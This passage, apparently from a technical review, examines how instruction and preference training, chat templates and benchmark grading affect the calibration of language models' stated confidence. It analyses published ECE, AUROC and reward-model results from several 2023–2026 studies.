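Tian and colleagues tested five assistants current in mid-2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities estimated from ten samples and of the confidence the models stated when the prompt asked for a single guess.

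| | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

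Stated confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but it halved the ECE in only three, all on TriviaQA. The claim of halving is based more on results from another prompt, which asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Using the guess with the highest probability at least halved the ECE in 8 of the 15 comparisons.

The sampled estimates were at a disadvantage in two ways. When the researchers fitted a temperature to each signal, stated confidence had the lower ECE in all 15 comparisons, but the sampled estimates could not benefit fully from the correction. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is 100%, and no temperature can lower it, because 1 raised to any power is 1. For the Claude models, the researchers also kept the default sampling setting, which discards the least likely tokens once the likelier ones add up to 70%. These samples agree more often than the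 model's full probabilities would imply. Using 20 samples instead of ten for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference, so the small number of samples probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

Llama-2-70B-Chat shows why a lower ECE is not always an improvement. On TriviaQA, its stated confidence had less than half the ECE of the sampled estimates, but its Brier score after temperature scaling was worse, at 0.186 against 0.156. It was also worse at ranking answers. The accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off, was 0.793 for stated confidence and 0.865 for the sampled estimates. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was better on both measures. Sampling this model ten times would have worked better for finding doubtful trivia answers than using its stated confidence.

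These results are good evidence about which signal to use in the assistants of 2023, but not about how training changed stated confidence.

### The same signal before and after

Leng and colleagues first compared two pairs of existing models. One pair was an SFT version of Llama3-8B and a version trained further with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. The other was Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models spread their ratings fairly widely, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale. They found the same tendency on five other question sets.

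They also ran PPO themselves on SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 20,480 prompts with no request to state a confidence. The table gives the results before and after PPO when the models answered without first writing out any reasoning.

| | Llama3-8B accuracy | Llama3-8B ECE | Llama3-8B AUROC | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B ECE | Mistral-7B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12% → 11% | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 9% → 10% | 0.863 → 0.868 | 0.57 → 0.58 |
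| SciQ | 87% → 91% | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 88% → 89% | 0.095 → 0.097 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72% → 76% | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.59 → 0.58 | 77% → 77% | 0.163 → 0.177 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA | 41% → 47% | 0.461 → 0.425 | 0.55 → 0.54 | 57% → 58% | 0.331 → 0.334 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Object counting | 48% → 49% | 0.505 → 0.508 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 49% → 50% | 0.508 → 0.501 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Professional exams | 48% → 50% | 0.431 → 0.408 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 50% → 50% | 0.413 → 0.430 | 0.50 → 0.49 |

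Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO made calibration worse, with higher ECE and lower AUROC. When the models answered immediately, their figures support this for Mistral-7B, whose ECE rose on five of the six question sets, but Llama3-8B's ECE fell on four. They also tested both models with a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Across all 24 comparisons, ECE rose in 11 and fell in 13, while AUROC fell in 15 and rose in nine.

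The explanation is that accuracy changed too. Mean confidence equals accuracy plus the overconfidence score, and the overconfidence score can't exceed ECE, so

$$\text{mean confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

The two sides are equal if the model is overconfident at every confidence level it uses, which is plausible for most of these results. The sum on the right rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of about one percentage point, while accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points. PPO therefore probably raised the models' stated confidence in almost every comparison, as the results for the ready-made models also suggested, but accuracy usually rose more.

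Llama3-8B's results on GSM8K with reasoning are the clearest case. Its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 after PPO, but only because it solved more of the problems, raising its accuracy from 55% to 74%. By the sum above, its mean confidence was at most 98.5% before PPO and may have been as high as 99.6% afterwards.

The DPO results are similar. Leng and colleagues compared SFT and DPO versions of the same two model families, again on six question sets with two prompts. ECE fell in 10 of 12 comparisons for Llama3-8B and in 6 of 12 for Mistral-7B. The sum of accuracy and ECE rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

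Much of the overconfidence was there before preference training. For the SFT models in the PPO experiment, grouped by model and prompt, the sum of accuracy and ECE averaged between 93% and 96%, so PPO had little room to push their confidence ratings higher. The ratings also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones before or after PPO, with average AUROC between 0.55 and 0.57 before it and between 0.54 and 0.58 after.

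This limits what the experiment can show about larger models. If a model's stated confidence carried information before preference training, the training could destroy some of it. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that rate nearly everything at 9 or 10 have little such information to begin with.

### Admitting an error

A model can also express doubt by saying that an answer is wrong. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), models solved problems and then checked their answers by working backwards. Without preference training, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors during this check. The share fell to 44.7% after DPO on examples of forward reasoning, and it still fell, to 46.3%, after DPO on examples of backward checking.

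The drop is much larger than the changes in Leng and colleagues' ratings, but the rate of flagged errors is hard to interpret alone. A model that called every answer wrong would flag 100% of its errors. To tell whether DPO harmed discrimination, we would also need the share of correct answers that each model flagged. The DPO models were also more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot. The paper also lists a lower sampling temperature as a possible contributor to the drop.

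### Both signals, before and after

Testing the two well-known results together requires measuring both signals before and after training. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) came close in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They used MMLU questions to test base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion).

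They also separated the effect of training from that of the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into the user's messages and the assistant's. They ran each instruction-tuned model twice, once with its template and once with the same plain prompt as the base model. For token probabilities, they read the probability of each answer letter. For stated confidence, they showed the model the question with each of the four options in turn as the answer, and asked how confident it was, from 0% to 100%, that the answer was correct.

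The table compares the base models with the instruction-tuned models in their chat template.

| | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.348 → 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.173 → 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.454 → 0.654 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.404 → 0.676 |
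| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.456 → 0.713 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.521 → 0.677 |
| Average | 68% → 73% | 0.062 → 0.220 | 0.393 → 0.608 |

Both signals got worse in all six models, even though accuracy rose. P(True) and confidence in words, given on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", also got worse in all six. Average ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.288 for P(True) and from 0.340 to 0.501 for confidence in words.

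Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the paper are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of a few hundredths by chance. The base models' token probabilities were therefore about as well calibrated as the test could show, and the smallest rise in ECE, from 0.057 to 0.109, is uncertain. The other rises are too large for the small sample to matter.

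### How much comes from the chat template

On average, most of the harm to calibration remained when the researchers removed the template. The expected calibration error (ECE) of token probabilities rose from 0.062 to 0.220 with the template and to 0.193 without it. The ECE of stated percentages rose from 0.393 to 0.608 with the template and to 0.549 without it.

The template's effect varied a good deal between models. With the plain prompt, the stated percentages of Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.214, not much worse than the base model's 0.173, but the template raised it to 0.414. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the template reduced ECE from 0.649 to 0.513. An operator therefore can't tell from the average what the template does to a particular model.

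In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same three-way comparison for token probabilities on 22,267 factual questions. They counted wrong answers to which a model gave an average token probability of at least 95%.

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
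| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the models' weights account for most of the overconfidence, but that depends on how one divides the increase. Even with the plain prompt, training multiplied the number of confident errors by between 4 and 14. However, the increase with the plain prompt made up only about half of the added errors in Mistral-7B, a third in Qwen3-8B and a seventh in Llama-3-8B. The rest appeared only with the template. Counts of extreme errors are more sensitive than ECE to small rises in confidence near the top of the scale, which may be why the template looks more important here than on MMLU.

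Whether the problem comes from the weights or the chat template makes little practical difference to someone using an assistant, because chat products apply the template by default. The distinction matters for explaining the problem and choosing a fix, since a different prompt may be enough if the cause is in the template, while a cause in the weights calls for different training.

### Answers presented as the model's own

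Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used the template to change who appeared to have given an answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's earlier message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The instruction-tuned models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own.

| | Average rise in confidence | Average rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 16 points | 0.098 |
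| Stated percentage | 18 points | 0.179 |
| Words | 27 points | 0.261 |

The effect varied widely between models. Stated percentages rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only closed model in the study. When answers were presented as its own, the percentages it stated were 11 points higher and the confidence it expressed in words was 22 points higher.

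Stated percentages were also higher after preference training on questions without listed options, by an average of 10 points on GSM8K, 8 on TruthfulQA and 17 on an open-ended version of MMLU. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B's percentages rose by 30 points, but those of Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B rose by less than two.

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, would instead have raised confidence in the users' answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is correct, since it would have given a different answer if its confidence in this one had been low.

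That would be sensible reasoning about an answer the model had chosen. But in the main MMLU experiment, the researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so at least three of the four "own" answers to every question were ones the model would not have picked. They also asked whether "your answer" was correct when the answer was in the assistant's message, but whether "the answer" was correct when it was in the user's message. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of position and wording.

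Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose using the effect to reduce calibration error, by moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for a confidence. This lowered the average ECE of stated percentages from 0.608 to 0.429, close to the base models' 0.393. Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B reached a lower ECE than their base models. For confidence stated in words, the average ECE fell from 0.501 to 0.240, below the base models' 0.340.

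The remedy takes almost no effort, but the multiple-choice MMLU figures exaggerate its value. Only a quarter of the options in that test were correct, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve ECE. Results on questions without listed options are a fairer guide. On those questions, moving the answer reduced the ECE of stated percentages by an average of 0.080 on GSM8K, 0.063 on TruthfulQA and 0.148 on open-ended MMLU.

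### What rating all four options measures

The MMLU experiment mostly measures confidence in answers that the model did not choose, which also affects the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. People who ask an assistant how sure it is want to know about the answer it chose.

Suppose a model picks the right option on 70 of 100 questions and states 70% confidence in any answer presented as its own. It is perfectly calibrated on the options it actually picks. In the four-option test, however, it states 70% confidence in all 400 options, and 100 of them are correct. Its ECE is then 0.45, higher than that of Llama 3.1 70B in the table.

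The behaviour would still be a fault, because only one option can be correct and the four percentages for a question should therefore add up to 100%. For the instruction-tuned models, they added up to about 315% on average when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and about 243% when they appeared as the user's. This would affect a program that asks a model to rate several candidate answers. But the rise in ECE from 0.393 to 0.608 doesn't show whether, for an ordinary user, the model's confidence in its chosen answers has become less reliable, or by how much.

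The two ECE columns in the table aren't comparable. The average instruction-tuned model had an ECE of 0.220 for token probabilities and 0.608 for stated percentages, which looks like the reverse of what Tian and colleagues found. The paper describes both as covering all four options, but the token figures seem to cover only the chosen option. Gemma 3 4B in its chat template was wrong on 41.9% of the questions and had a token-probability ECE of 0.421. A model with that error rate that always gave its chosen letter a probability near 100% would have an ECE of about 0.42 if only the chosen letter counted, and about 0.21 over all four options. The stated percentages must cover all four options, because Gemma's ECE of 0.713 would be impossible if only the chosen option counted and the model was overconfident but right 58% of the time.

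The study is therefore evidence that each signal got worse, at least on its own test, but it does not show which signal is better in the finished models.

### Whether the base models' percentages mean anything

A comparison with base models also assumes that base models can answer a request for a percentage. An earlier attempt by Ghosh and colleagues failed because the base model used only the two extreme labels on its scale. To avoid interpreting free-form replies, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed the probability of every reply from "0%" to "100%", corrected it for how likely the model was to write that reply without seeing the question, and recorded the reply with the best score. This method produces a number from any model, but the number may not express confidence, and a user who put the same request to an assistant might well see a different number.

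Judged by Brier score, the percentages stated by five of the six base models were worse than a constant answer of 25%. Because a quarter of the options are correct, a model that gave that answer every time would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The five models scored between 0.317 and 0.447, and only Llama 3.1 70B beat the constant answer, with 0.141. The same six models did much better on P(True), averaging 0.163, so they contained information about which options were right that their stated percentages mostly failed to convey in usable form.

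The stated confidence of those five models was already a poor guide to correctness, and preference training made it worse. Only Llama 3.1 70B stated percentages worth taking at face value before training, so it is the most informative case. Its ECE more than doubled, and its Brier score rose from 0.141 to 0.250.

Much of that damage looks repairable, because the instruction-tuned model's percentages, though far too high, still separated right options from wrong ones reasonably well. Resolution, which measures this separation, equals the calibration term plus 0.1875 minus the Brier score. The calibration term is an average of squared gaps, so it can't be smaller than the square of ECE, 0.414² ≈ 0.171. Resolution is therefore at least about 0.171 + 0.1875 − 0.250 ≈ 0.109, out of a possible 0.1875. Replacing each stated confidence with the actual accuracy at that level would lower the Brier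 score to about 0.08 or less, better than the base model's uncorrected 0.141. The same correction would also improve the base model, and the published figures do not show which model would then score better.

### Which training stage is responsible

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with finished "instruction-tuned" releases, so the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT or, for some models, reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR). Huang and colleagues tracked token probabilities in a single Llama-3.1-8B lineage from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. They found that SFT narrowed the model's choice of first token and that preference training then widened the top answer's lead, including when that answer was wrong.

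The closest evidence on how SFT and preference training separately affect stated confidence comes from comparing the two studies. Leng and colleagues began with SFT models that already rated most of their answers near the top of the scale, and PPO raised the average rating by about one point. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues began with base models, and the average ECE of their stated percentages rose by 0.215. The studies used different models, questions and scoring, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of SFT. But the contrast makes SFT a plausible cause of overconfidence. Example responses in SFT data rarely express doubt in numbers, and a model that learns to imitate confident answers may learn to rate them highly before preference training begins.

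## Why would preference training raise stated confidence?

The usual explanation has three steps: people prefer answers that sound confident, reward models learn this preference from people's choices, and training against a reward model amplifies it. The second and third steps have good experimental support. The evidence for the first is weaker, because people's recorded choices favor confident answers only slightly, and this may partly reflect the quality of the answers.

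### What raters choose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") in four preference datasets, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the responses that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. But expressions of certainty were also rarer in the chosen responses (2.72% versus 2.95%).

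In direct comparisons, raters picked plain statements about 9% more often than responses expressing certainty or responses expressing doubt, and they picked responses expressing doubt 8% less often than those expressing certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt and not in favour of certainty. The comparison between certainty and doubt matters most for stated confidence, because a model that has to give a number can't give a plain statement instead.

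Raters may also have rejected hedged responses because they were more often wrong. When the same researchers tested nine models on MMLU questions, 53% of answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. If the preference data are similar, raters who cared only about correctness would also have rejected hedged responses more often. To rule this out, a test would need to show raters the same answer with and without the hedge.

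The base and SFT versions of GPT-3 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. The GPT-3 comparison suggests that RLHF caused the change, not SFT, at least for confidence expressed in words, although the three versions were separate releases that may have differed in other ways. Models could also pick up such habits earlier in training, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) extends the search for biased wording to pretraining text and four instruction datasets.

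### What reward models learn

A reward model gives each response a score $r$, and its training assumes that the chance of response A beating response B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This gives a rough idea of how large the penalty for doubt should be. In Zhou and colleagues' counts, the odds that raters chose a response with an expression of doubt were 4.47 to 5.02, or 0.89. If nothing else about those responses mattered, a reward model that reproduced the raters' choices would take about 0.12 off the score, since $\ln 0.89 \approx -0.12$.

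Actual penalties can be much larger. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, whose training data included the four datasets. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. By the formula, the gap of 2.68 between the last two means that an answer expressing certainty would beat one expressing doubt about 94% of the time.

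The size of the penalty depends heavily on the test. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) gave the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones complete answers to multiple-choice questions. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). The OpenAssistant model had the mildest bias of the five. The first two columns of figures below are for MMLU, and the last is an average over four question sets.

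| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated directly | Hedged right answer beats a direct wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 points |
| OpenAssistant | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 points |

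It is reasonable for a reward model to score a right answer higher without a hedge, but the reward models also penalized hedges in wrong answers, where a hedge is an improvement. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the direct version of a wrong answer usually scored higher than the hedged version. In 15 of the 20, a direct wrong answer usually scored higher than a hedged right one.

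The exception in the first test was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options. In that case, the hedged version of a wrong answer won 62.6% of the time.

The penalty for hedging depends somewhat on correctness. Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. On MMLU, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one 95.8% of the time when its ranking was correct, and 82.3% when it was not. The gap was smaller for Skywork-Llama-8B, the strongest of the five on a general benchmark for reward models, at 99.7% against 98.6%.

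Leng and colleagues tested numerical confidence using pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as better. They made two copies of each response and appended a random confidence score to each, high (7 to 10) in one copy and low (0 to 3) in the other. Both models in their main test, a reward model and a DPO model that can serve as one, consistently favoured the copy with the high score, for the worse responses as well as the better ones.

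Reward models are rarely trained on numerical confidence scores, because existing preference datasets generally contain no requests for them. Their preference for high scores must therefore generalize from something else. They may have learned it from verbal expressions of doubt, or a line such as "Confidence: 9" may resemble a good mark for the response.

Reward models can also acquire preferences that people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A reward model's bias can therefore exceed the small bias among raters. The study didn't test hedging, but it found that reward models favoured vague answers far more than people did, so they don't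 penalise every way of avoiding a commitment.

### How training amplifies a small bonus

The formula given earlier for RLHF, $\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight, applies to confidence statements too.

Suppose a model has written an answer and must now add either "90%" or "60%". If the reward model gives a bonus $b$ for the higher number, dividing one probability by the other gives

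$$\frac{\pi(90\%)}{\pi(60\%)} = \frac{\pi_0(90\%)}{\pi_0(60\%)} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

Training thus multiplies the odds of the higher number by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

Suppose the starting model says "90%" after 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Preference training raises the odds of saying "90%" after a right answer from 70:30 (about 2.3) to 17.2, a probability of about 95%. After a wrong answer, the odds rise from 40:60 (about 0.67) to 4.9, a probability of about 83%. The table assumes that 80% of the answers are right, and its last column shows the result if wrong answers earn only half the bonus.

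| | Before training | Same bonus for all answers | Half the bonus for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90%" after right answers | 70% | 95% | 95% |
| "90%" after wrong answers | 40% | 83% | 64% |
| Mean stated confidence | 79% | 88% | 87% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

A bonus that ignores correctness therefore harms discrimination as well as calibration. It multiplies the odds of a confident answer by the same factor whether the answer is right or wrong. Because neither share of confident answers can exceed 100%, the two shares end up closer together. If wrong answers get half the bonus, AUROC stays at 0.65, though confidence still rises too far. So it matters a good deal whether reward models penalise doubt less when an answer is wrong. Most of those in Fein and colleagues' tests did so to some extent.

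The model's probabilities would still contain the information lost from the text. The odds of the model writing "90%" are 3.5 times as high for right answers as for wrong ones, both before and after training. Someone who could read the probability of "90%" could divide the odds by 7.4 to recover the odds from before training, but a user who sees only the reply could not.

Since the bonus is divided by $\beta$, even a small bias can have a large effect. The penalty of 0.12 estimated from raters' choices would multiply the odds by about 3 at $\beta = 0.1$. Leng and colleagues started their PPO runs with $\beta = 0.05$ for Mistral-7B and $\beta = 0.01$ for Llama3-8B. At 0.05, a bonus of 0.2 would multiply the odds by about 55. Training approaches these limits only if it runs long enough, and Leng and colleagues went through their prompts only once. The formula also applies only if the model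 writes confidence statements during training. If the prompts never elicit them, the bonus can act only indirectly, through whatever the model learns from other responses.

### Changing the reward

If a biased reward raises stated confidence, correcting the reward should lower it. Leng and colleagues tried two corrections.

The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model before PPO begins. It appends random high and low confidence scores to pairs of responses that clearly differ in quality, then fine-tunes the reward model to score the better response higher when it states high confidence than when it states low confidence, and the reverse for the worse response. This needs no answer key, because the existing preference labels show which response is better.

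The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence statement, obtains a score $\hat r$ for the rest of the response, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With the stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward becomes

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

A response that scores one point above the average gains a point if the model states full confidence and loses a point if it states zero confidence. The reverse is true for a response that scores one point below the average.

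In both experiments, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for the model's confidence. Ordinary PPO on prompts without these requests would differ from PPO-M in both the prompts and the reward model, so the researchers also ran PPO on the modified prompts with the uncorrected reward model. This control differs from PPO-M only in its reward model.

The table averages the published results for answers without written reasoning over six question sets. The mean stated confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE.

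| | Llama3-8B: accuracy + ECE | Llama3-8B: ECE | Llama3-8B: AUROC | Mistral-7B: accuracy + ECE | Mistral-7B: ECE | Mistral-7B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO (SFT) | 94% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PPO, no confidence requests | 95% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 96% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| PPO, with confidence requests | 100% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 97% | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| PPO-M | 92% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
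| PPO-C | 87% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 90% | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The control run on Llama3-8B behaved much as the derivation predicts. On GSM8K and object counting, accuracy and ECE summed to exactly 100% and AUROC was 0.5, as would happen if the model rated every answer 10 out of 10. Mistral-7B moved in the same direction, but much less.

With the corrected reward model, ECE was lower than in the control in all 12 comparisons, six for each language model. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, which is too little to explain the drop of about 0.08 in ECE, so the models must have stated less confidence. This result is the strongest evidence that the reward affects stated confidence, because the prompts and the training algorithm were the same.

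The PPO-M result doesn't show that reward bias causes most of the overconfidence. PPO-M removes a bonus for confidence, but it also rewards low confidence in poor responses. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on confidence would better isolate the effect of the bias. PPO-M also left most of the overconfidence in place. Llama3-8B was right on 54% of the questions after PPO-M, and its mean confidence may still have been as high as 92%. Much of that overconfidence was there before PPO, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model helps preserve it.

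The results for discrimination are less consistent. PPO-M had a higher AUROC than the control on five of the six question sets in Llama3-8B, but a lower one on most of them in Mistral-7B. A version of the correction for DPO worked better, giving Mistral-7B an average AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 after ordinary DPO on the same response pairs. A reward that links confidence to quality can therefore improve discrimination as well as lower confidence.

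Fein and colleagues removed the penalty for doubt in a different way. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and subtracted it. The average loss of accuracy on hedged right answers fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, stayed at 70.1%, so the reward models could apparently identify good responses without the penalty. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards.

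### Sharpening without a biased reward

Another possible cause is preference collapse, in which a model's preference for one response becomes more extreme than people's. This can happen without a reward model that scores confident answers higher. The idea comes from earlier work, including *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024). Xiao and colleagues' evidence is about token probabilities, but the same process could affect the tokens in which a model states its confidence.

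The effect of sharpening would depend on which number the model was already more likely to state. In the example above, the starting model is more likely to state "90%" than "60%" after right answers, and the reverse after wrong ones. Raising the probabilities to the power 2.5 and rescaling them would raise the share of "90%" from 70% to 89% after right answers and lower it from 40% to 27% after wrong ones. AUROC would rise from 0.65 to 0.81, so sharpening would help this model, although a uniform bonus for confidence would harm it.

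Most of the SFT models that researchers have tested, however, already give high ratings to both right and wrong answers. If a model says "90%" after 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, the same sharpening raises those shares to 99.6% and 97% and lowers AUROC from 0.55 to 0.51. Preference collapse and a biased reward have similar effects in such a model, so either could have caused the small rise in confidence after ordinary PPO.

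However, preference collapse alone is a poor explanation for why PPO-M and its control differed by about eight points in stated confidence, because both used the same algorithm, penalty weight and prompts.

### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also train and select models by their test scores, and most tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still score an admission of ignorance below a fairly good response that contains false claims.

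Under right-or-wrong marking, a model with any chance of being right gets a better expected score by answering. If it has a 60% chance, answering earns 0.6 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. The paper proposes telling the model that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points, and a model that is 60% likely to be right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

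*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

They also tried a simple remedy on four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models, but it also reduced right ones. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. Grading can affect a model even if it isn't trained on any benchmark, because developers use scores to choose data and algorithms.

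This argument explains why a model answers when it should decline, but it doesn't directly explain why the model states 90% instead of 60%. A marker who checks only the answer gives the same score whatever confidence the model states, so $b$ is zero in the notation above. Higher stated confidence would have to come from generalization, for example if a model that learns to guess without hedging also learns to rate its guesses highly.

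This pressure also applies, at least as much, to training on checkable answers (RLVR), where the reward is often this kind of right-or-wrong mark. Preference training could even counteract it, if raters or reward models recognise a false answer and prefer an honest "I don't know". The tests on hedged answers suggest that current reward models often fail to do so, although those tests didn't include outright refusals to answer.

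## How much depends on how the model is asked and scored?

A model's measured calibration depends heavily on the wording of the request, the response scale and the scoring method. Some of these choices change the result by more than preference training did in the experiments above. They especially complicate comparisons between a base model and an assistant, because the two often respond differently to the same prompt.

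### Different prompts and repeated sampling

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight question sets. When the prompt only asked for an answer and a confidence, the models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63. The other four had ECEs between 0.38 and 0.52 and AUROCs barely above chance.

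The researchers then tried four other prompts. In the first three, they asked the model either to reason before answering, to state its confidence in each step, or to give several guesses with probabilities. In the fourth, they showed the model its own answer in a new chat session and asked how likely it was to be correct. These prompts generally improved calibration, but none was best for every model and question set.

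A better ECE did not always mean better self-assessment. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81 on GSM8K. When the prompt asked for reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE fell to 0.064, equal to its error rate, but its AUROC fell to 0.5 because every answer had the same confidence.

When Xiong and colleagues asked models for a confidence in each step, they multiplied those confidences to get the overall one. The result therefore depends partly on how many steps the model divides the work into. A model that states 95% for each step ends up with 77% if it uses five steps and 60% if it uses ten.

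They also asked GPT-3.5 each question five times and used the share of answers that agreed as its confidence. The table compares this with the confidence GPT-3.5 stated in a single answer. The model used reasoning in both cases.

| | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.101 | 0.063 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
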